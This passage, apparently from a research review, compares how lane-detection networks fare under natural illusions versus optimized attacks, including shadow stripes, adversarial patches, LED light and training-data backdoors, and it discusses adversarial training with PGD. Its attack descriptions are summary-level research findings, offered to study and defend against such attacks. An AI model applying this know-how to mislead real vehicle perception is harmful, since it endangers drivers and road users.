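LanEvil averages a detector's performance losses over many illusions, while an attack keeps only the most damaging marking it finds, so the same detectors can get very different results in the two tests.

Suppose a randomly placed line misleads detector A 1% of the time and detector B 5% of the time. By the standard of an illusion benchmark, A is five times as robust. Sato and Chen's search ran for 200 rounds. If each round were an independent random try, the chance of finding at least one line that works would be:

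detector A: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

detector B: 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ = more than 99.9%

A real search uses the results of earlier tries, so it would probably reduce the difference further. This may be why the patch had a 98% success rate against both SCNN and LaneATT. When nearly every attack succeeds, success rates can't be used to tell which detector is more robust. Testing weaker attacks, or measuring how much searching is needed before an attack succeeds, would distinguish detectors better.

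### Attacks on newer detectors

Later attack studies include some of the other detectors in LanEvil or close relatives of them, but their results don't extend the ranking.

The most relevant study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, tested computed sunlit stripes on CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. CLRerNet is a successor to CLRNet, and the other two networks detect the drivable area as well as lane lines. All three detected some of the stripes as lane lines. CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet did so over a wide range of sideways stripe positions, and HybridNets mainly when the stripe was close to the center line or the curb.

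CLRerNet has one of the best shadow scores on CULane, and CLRNet had the smallest relative F1 drop in LanEvil. Neither result implies that a detector can resist a stripe whose shape was found by searching for one that deceives it.

In simulated drives with OpenPilot, a single false stripe didn't make the car leave its lane. After passing the stripe, the car went back to following the real line or the curb. It left the lane only when two parallel stripes formed a complete false lane, which it did in 93% of cases on average with the longest stripes. Railings also cast parallel shadows, but rarely a lane's width apart, so an accidental shadow is less likely to have this effect.

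The researchers also tested a Honda Civic running OpenPilot, which followed a pair of sunlit stripes into cardboard barriers. The real lines were only 1.6 meters apart, and a Civic is about 1.8 meters wide, so the car couldn't have stayed between them. The test shows that OpenPilot can follow sunlit stripes on real pavement, but not how it would behave in a lane of normal width.

Filtering the images before detection gave little protection. Tracking the lines over time prevented 58.5% to 68.0% of the cases in which the system accepted a false lane. Tracking should also help against accidental stripes, at least those that appear only briefly.

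*AdvLIM-LD* (2025) uses modulated LED light to disrupt detectors, including GANet, which lost the most accuracy in LanEvil. It reports that accuracy fell by an average of 55.37% when the attack carried over to other tasks, and by more than 80% for the source models in physical trials. These averages don't show whether GANet was more or less vulnerable than the others. Flickering light is also a different disturbance from a road marking.

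In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic tested SCNN and three other segmentation detectors, all trained on CULane, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They added an optimized patch either directly to the camera image, where it stayed in the same position, or to the simulated road, where it moved in the image as the car approached.

| Detector | Success, patch in camera image | Success, patch on road |
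|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 98.33% |
| ERFNet | 98.96% | 20.69% |
| RESA | 100.00% | 66.66% |
| SCNN | 100.00% | 47.50% |

ResNet-50 went from the lowest success rate to the highest. The figures in the first column are too close to 100% to rank the detectors, so only the second column is useful for that, and it has two flaws. Blazevic and colleagues left out scenarios that a detector couldn't complete without the patch, so the detectors may have been tested on different roads. They also used 250 rounds of optimization against SCNN and 500 against the others, which could make SCNN look more robust than it is.

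The results also depend on how success is defined. Blazevic and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left the road or if the detector stopped finding enough lines, which made the car brake. Every successful attack on SCNN ended with the car stopped, and with the patch on the road the car had strayed only 6 centimeters on average. These attacks would have failed under Sato and Chen's rule, although a car stopped in a highway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it.

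*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) studies attacks on the training of lane detectors, including LaneATT and SCNN. The attacker alters 10% of the training images so that the detector makes errors in response to a particular pattern, which in one version looks like mud on the road. The success rate depends on the altered training, so it is weak evidence of how an untampered detector would handle real mud.

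### Tests that combine both kinds of disturbance

A direct comparison requires natural and optimized disturbances in the same study. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nearly meets this requirement. It is a simulator-based benchmark that supports lane detection and offers 20 natural corruptions at five severity levels, as well as digital, physical and backdoor attacks.

But Li and colleagues used the corruptions to test object detectors, which find cars and pedestrians. They tested the lane detector CLRNet only against digital attacks, which alter the camera's data rather than the road, so no lane detector has a score for both kinds of disturbance. Since the benchmark already includes the corruptions, running CLRNet on them would be a small addition.

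*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests each model under both attacks and six natural corruptions, such as snow and low contrast. These models plan the car's path directly from sensor data, so their errors can't be compared with misplaced lane lines. None of the six corruptions is an environmental illusion.

### How many detectors a real test would need

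Three detectors can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated tests have a one-in-six chance of producing the same ranking. LanEvil's three measures in the table above produce three different rankings, so an attack result unrelated to illusions would have an even chance of matching one of them.

Two rankings of four detectors would agree completely by chance 1 time in 24. A two-sided test doubles that probability to 1 in 12, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Significance requires at least five detectors ranked in exactly the same order. Since real rankings rarely agree perfectly, a useful study would need many more detectors.

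Suppose the true correlation between robustness to illusions and robustness to optimized markings is 0.6, which is fairly strong. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r into a value z whose random error is nearly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. With n detectors, its standard error is 1 / √(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% level, z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero:

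n = 3 + (2.80 / 0.693)² = 19.3

The study would need 20 detectors, or 21 with the usual correction for rank correlations. It would need only 10 if the true correlation were 0.8, but 47 if it were 0.4.

Testing optimized markings on all seven LanEvil detectors would therefore not be enough. With a true correlation of 0.6, seven detectors would give a significant result only about 28% of the time. A measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.93.

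Even 20 may be too few. The calculation assumes independent detectors, so five versions of LaneATT with different backbones would count as fewer than five. It also leaves out measurement error. A success rate near 50% from 40 drives has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and this noise makes a true correlation look weaker than it is.

Researchers could feasibly find 20 suitable detectors, since Zhao and colleagues trained more than a dozen for HG-Lane alone. They should train all of them on the same images and test them on both kinds of marking on the same roads. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left adversarial markings out of LanEvil, but its scenes are editable, so researchers could place a computed line, a line drawn by eye and a tire mark on the same stretch of simulated road and compare each with the clean version.

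## Does training against attacks help with shadows, glare and weather?

Three shared detectors are too few to show whether detectors that resist illusions also resist optimized markings. Another approach is to change how a network is trained and see what else changes. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image with the original labels. If this also improved lane detection in shadow, glare and fog, carmakers could work on attacks and natural conditions at the same time.

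The standard way to alter the images is projected gradient descent (PGD). For every color value in the image, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the model's error. It moves each value a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change from the original that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. The limit is typically 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the altered image looks almost the same as the original.

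### When protection against the worst case is enough

There is a simple argument for expecting a link. Suppose an attacker may choose any disturbance from a certain set, and every natural disturbance also belongs to that set. Then:

average natural loss ≤ worst natural loss ≤ worst loss the attacker can cause

Here "loss" is any measure of how wrong the detector is. The first step holds because an average can't exceed the largest value, and the second because allowing more disturbances can't lower the largest loss. So a detector that does well against every possible attack must also do well against natural disturbances.

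The converse is false, because an attacker needs only one harmful marking, however rare such markings are on ordinary roads.

The argument is also of little use for detectors that attacks can defeat. If attacks succeed in 98% of drives, it follows only that natural disturbances of the same kind cause failures in at most 98%. A detector with a lower worst-case failure rate can still fail more often on natural disturbances. For example, one with a worst-case rate of 40% could fail on 30% of natural disturbances, while another with a worst-case rate of 90% fails on only 5%.

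In practice, researchers know only the worst case their search has found, which may not be the true worst case. For example, PolyLaneNet looked robust to drawn lines until Sato and Chen tested it on lines computed to attack another detector.

Natural disturbances often change an image more than the attacks used in training do. A shadow that darkens asphalt from brightness level 120 to 60 changes it by 60 levels, while PGD attacks are usually limited to 8. Fog and glare can also change large parts of the image by dozens of levels. An attack that puts a gray patch on the road comes closer to natural conditions, since the patch could include something like a tire mark, but it couldn't reproduce fog. Whether training against an attack also protects against a natural disturbance therefore depends on what changes the attacker was allowed to make.

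### From errors in random noise to the nearest error

Robustness to attacks is precisely linked to robustness to one kind of disturbance, random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. They asked how far a correctly classified image should be from the nearest misclassified one, given how often the classifier fails when random noise is added.

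An image with n color values is a point in a space with n dimensions, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and the original image is at distance d from this boundary. Gaussian noise of size s adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s to every color value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The error rate p is the chance that it exceeds d:

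p = Φ(−d / s), so d = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with color values between 0 and 1, noise of size s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23.

The noise itself is much longer, typically s × √n, which is 5.54 for the small images in CIFAR-10, a standard classification dataset. A color image of 1280 by 720 pixels, the size of TuSimple's and LanEvil's images, has 2,764,800 color values, so the noise typically has length 0.1 × 1,663 = 166. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is then about 700 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Changing about 3,500 of the 2.76 million values by one brightness level each would cover that distance. An attacker can succeed with such a small change because all of it can point toward the boundary, while almost all of the random noise points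 in other directions.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise size that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD searched for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

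A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at rate p, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of −s × Φ⁻¹(p). A network that makes errors in noise therefore can't be secure against small attacks on noisy images.

Both results apply when each image either is or isn't an error. For a lane detector, one could count an image as an error when a line fails the 85% test, but Ford and colleagues did not test any lane detectors.

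### Why a tire mark is out of reach

A tire mark changes thousands of neighboring color values in the same direction, which independent noise practically never does. Suppose a mark covers 3,000 pixels and darkens all three color values of each by 0.2. The length of this change is 0.2 × √9,000 ≈ 19, which is much shorter than the typical noise in an image of this size but 80 times the distance to the nearest error in the example.

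Noise of size 0.1 would have to be 190 standard deviations from its average to reach as far as the tire mark in that direction, so testing a detector on noisy images doesn't show how it handles the tire mark. Knowing that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 doesn't show this either, because that error may lie in a different direction. Even if adversarial training pushed the nearest error out to a distance of 1, the tire mark would still be 19 times as far away.

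The same applies to the stripes from a railing and other local, structured illusions. A detector can handle noise and small attacks well and still mistake every tire mark for a lane line, or it can reject tire marks but handle noise and small attacks poorly.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

Ford and colleagues also compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one on 15 kinds of image corruption. The table shows some of the accuracies, averaged over five severity levels.

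| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (camera grain) | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| Average over all 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

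Adversarial training raised average accuracy, but mostly on images with noise and some kinds of blur. It didn't help with snow, and it considerably lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast, which matter more on the road than noise or blur. In the densest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. Training on random noise instead of attacks also lowered average accuracy in fog, to 71.5%.

Ford and colleagues leave the cause of these losses to future research. One plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint differences, which are all that fog leaves. In the heaviest fog of FoggyCULane, a brightness difference of 100 levels between paint and asphalt shrinks to about 14 levels at a relative distance of 0.25. An attack with a limit of 8 levels can erase that line by darkening the paint by 8 and brightening the asphalt by 8, a combined change of 16. It can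 also draw a faint line where there is none. A detector trained on such images could learn to ignore faint lines, including real ones in fog and worn ones on pale concrete.

A network trained to resist attacks can do worse than an ordinary one even in noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. The first network appears to have learned to round every pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

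### Pasting misleading image regions into training images

The only direct evidence on lane detectors and illusions comes from LanEvil. Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrained LaneATT and UltraFast, both with 18-layer backbones, using several methods meant to improve robustness. Adversarial training with PGD lowered accuracy by 1.45 points on average. Four simpler methods, such as covering part of the image, changing its colors or blending two images, typically raised it by less than 1.5 points.

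Their own method, Attention Area Mixing, gained 3.76 points. It works as follows:

1. The program selects hard examples, meaning images on which the detector scores below the dataset's average.
2. For each one, it calculates an attention map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influenced the detector's output.
3. It smooths the map, keeps the areas above a threshold and discards very small ones.
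4. It compares these areas with the true lane lines. If an area overlaps too little with them, the detector was relying on the wrong part of the image, so the program cuts out a rectangle around it and saves it.
5. It blends a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image, using the true lines to decide where to put it. The labels stay the same.

A saved rectangle might contain a curb or the edge of a barrier. The labels don't change, so the detector is penalized if it reports the pasted feature as a lane line.

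The 2026 version, Attention Area Mixing++, also collects low-attention regions, which had little influence on the output. It pastes high-attention regions into low-attention places and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 4.23 points, again for LaneATT and UltraFast.

Illusions had lowered the accuracy of these two detectors by an average of 4.88 points. The gains equal 77% and 87% of that loss, but they count as recovery from illusions only if accuracy on the original images stayed the same. Pasting in extra image regions adds variety to the training data and could make a detector better on all roads, with or without illusions.

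Two other results suggest that at least part of the improvement is general. When Zhang and colleagues varied the new method's settings, LaneATT reached accuracies of 89% to 90% and F1 scores of 83 to 84. In the main test, its accuracy on the original images was only 78.85% and its F1 score was 53.80. Either the method greatly improved LaneATT's general ability, or the two tests used different images or versions of the detector.

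The other result comes from DriveLM and Dolphins, two of the driving vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues combined the pasted regions with a short text before each question, which they had tuned to direct the model's attention to the road. This raised the GPT score by 3.82 points on average, although illusions had lowered it by only about 1.9 points for these two models. Resistance to illusions therefore can't explain the whole gain.

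Extra false lines don't lower accuracy, so F1 or the false positive rate would show more directly whether a detector had learned not to report a curb or a tire mark as a lane line.

### What the PGD result can prove

Zhang and colleagues infer from the weak results of existing methods that environmental illusions differ from ordinary adversarial noise and corruption and need their own defenses. The tire-mark calculation shows that the difference is real, but a loss of 1.45 points is weak evidence for it.

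Adversarial training usually lowers performance on undisturbed images. In Ford and colleagues' test, the adversarially trained classifier scored 86.8% in the mildest fog, while the ordinary one scored 94.9%. Since such thin fog barely affects the ordinary classifier, most of this 8-point gap is probably the drop that adversarial training causes even without fog.

PGD training could have had the same cost on LanEvil. Suppose it lowered LaneATT's accuracy by 3 points on the original images and by 1.45 points on the disturbed ones. With LaneATT's published scores as the starting point, the results would be:

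| Training | Original images | Disturbed images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (published) | 78.85 | 73.53 | 5.32 |
| PGD (invented example) | 75.85 | 72.08 | 3.77 |

In this example, PGD training makes the detector worse overall but reduces the effect of illusions by more than a quarter. If accuracy on the original images had stayed the same, the drop caused by illusions would have grown to 6.77 points. The change in disturbed accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether training reduced the effect of illusions.

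The result also can't be extended to optimized markings. PGD noise changes every pixel slightly, while a drawn line changes a small area a lot, so a detector trained against PGD noise could still be vulnerable to drawn lines. The failure of PGD training therefore doesn't show that resistance to drawn lines is unrelated to resistance to tire marks.

Attention Area Mixing is closer to training against optimized markings in that it selects local features that misled the detector, although it takes them from existing images instead of computing new ones. Its larger gain suggests that worst-case training could help with illusions if the attacks resembled them. Researchers could test this by training a detector on lines from Sato and Chen's search and then scoring it on both the original and the disturbed images in LanEvil.

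### Driving systems that improved against both

Two studies of other driving models report gains against both attacks and natural corruptions. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* tests UniAD and VAD, two models that plan a path directly from camera images. Its method adds adversarial noise to the images and to the signals passed between the model's parts, such as the tracking, mapping and planning modules. It computes all the noise to raise the whole model's error, and during training it adjusts how much each part counts.

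The table shows the average distance in meters between the planned path and the correct one over three seconds.

| Model | Images | Ordinary training | PGD training | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Clean | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| UniAD | Under PGD attack | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| VAD | Clean | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| VAD | Under PGD attack | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |

PGD training made VAD worse even against PGD attacks, because the cost on clean images was larger than the benefit. The loss on LanEvil could have the same cause. (VAD's last result is strange. After module-wise training, it planned better under attack than on clean images, so the attack may have been too weak to be a good test.)

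Under six natural corruptions, module-wise training reduced the average planning error by 0.15 meters. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is relative to ordinary training or to the other adversarial methods. If the baseline is UniAD with ordinary training, the corruptions added about 0.35 meters less error after module-wise training than before, since module-wise training had raised UniAD's error on clean images by 0.20 meters.

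This is the best evidence here that training against attacks can help with natural disturbances. However, two of the six corruptions are random noise, where we would also expect a benefit from Ford and colleagues' results. The other four are snow, frost, spatter and low contrast, and an average over all six could hide a loss on low contrast like the one Ford and colleagues found.

In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different approach for networks that combine images from several cameras into a view from above. Their add-on predicts the current view from the previous one and the car's movement, then uses mainly the information from the current, possibly disturbed images that fits this prediction.

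During training, Zhuo and colleagues disturbed the images with two kinds of attack (PGD and a simpler one-step version), fog, excess brightness and lost camera frames. They tested the add-on on these five and on five disturbances that it hadn't met in training. The score was the IoU between the predicted and the true areas covered by vehicles. For a network called LSS, which scored 33.0% on clean images, the add-on had these effects:

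| Disturbance | In training | LSS alone | LSS with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | Yes | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| Fog | Yes | 9.9% | 28.4% |
| C&W attack | No | 8.8% | 30.8% |
| Snow | No | 10.3% | 28.4% |
| Darkness | No | 8.1% | 28.4% |

The gains are large and extend to new attacks and new natural corruptions. But the training included both kinds of disturbance, so the results can't show whether training on one helps with the other. To find out, Zhuo and colleagues would have to train one version only on attacks and another only on natural corruptions, then test each version on both.

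The natural-corruption scores are also very similar. With SimpleBEV, another tested network, they all lie between 33.71% and 33.79%, whether the problem is fog, noise, darkness or failed cameras. These disturbances remove very different amounts of information, so the add-on probably relies much more on its prediction from earlier images than on the disturbed ones.

That strategy would be much less useful against a tire mark. The mark stays on the road and moves through the images exactly as a lane line would, so a prediction from earlier images would include it. Zhuo and colleagues found that performance held up over 50 disturbed frames in a row, but those disturbances were in the camera images, not on the road.

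### Even snow and blur rank models differently

Natural disturbances don't all test the same ability either. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 driving models, most of which use a vision-language model to plan the car's path. They ranked the models by planning score on clean images and again under each of nine corruptions, none of which was an attack.

To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of models:

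rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Eleven models form 55 pairs. In snow, the two models switched order in 17 pairs and kept the same order in 38, so the correlation was (38 − 17) / 55 = 0.38.

| Corruption | Rank correlation with clean images | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
| Darkening | 0.82 | 5 |
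| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |

The model AutoVLA fell from sixth place on clean images to last in fog and snow, while OneVL rose from seventh to second in snow. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.38 isn't significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Some of the changes in rank may mean little, because several of the best models have nearly equal scores on clean images and a small loss can reorder them.

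These rankings use the score rather than the drop in score, so a model can keep its rank through general ability. That makes the low correlation in snow more striking, but it also means the correlations don't measure how two kinds of robustness are related.

Fu and colleagues tested more directly whether training against one disturbance helps with others. They trained a planner on clean, blurred and darkened images. This cut the average drop in its score under blur and darkening from 2.20 to 0.38 points on a 100-point scale, without lowering its score on clean images. Under three corruptions that weren't in the training data, one version of the planner lost 0.61 points less on average, but almost all of this improvement came from motion blur, which is closely related to the blur it had trained on. Its score hardly improved under JPEG compression and noise.

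The final and most robust model, DriveBase+, was also trained on blurred and darkened images. Blur lowered its score by only 0.4 points, but snow lowered it by 5.3.
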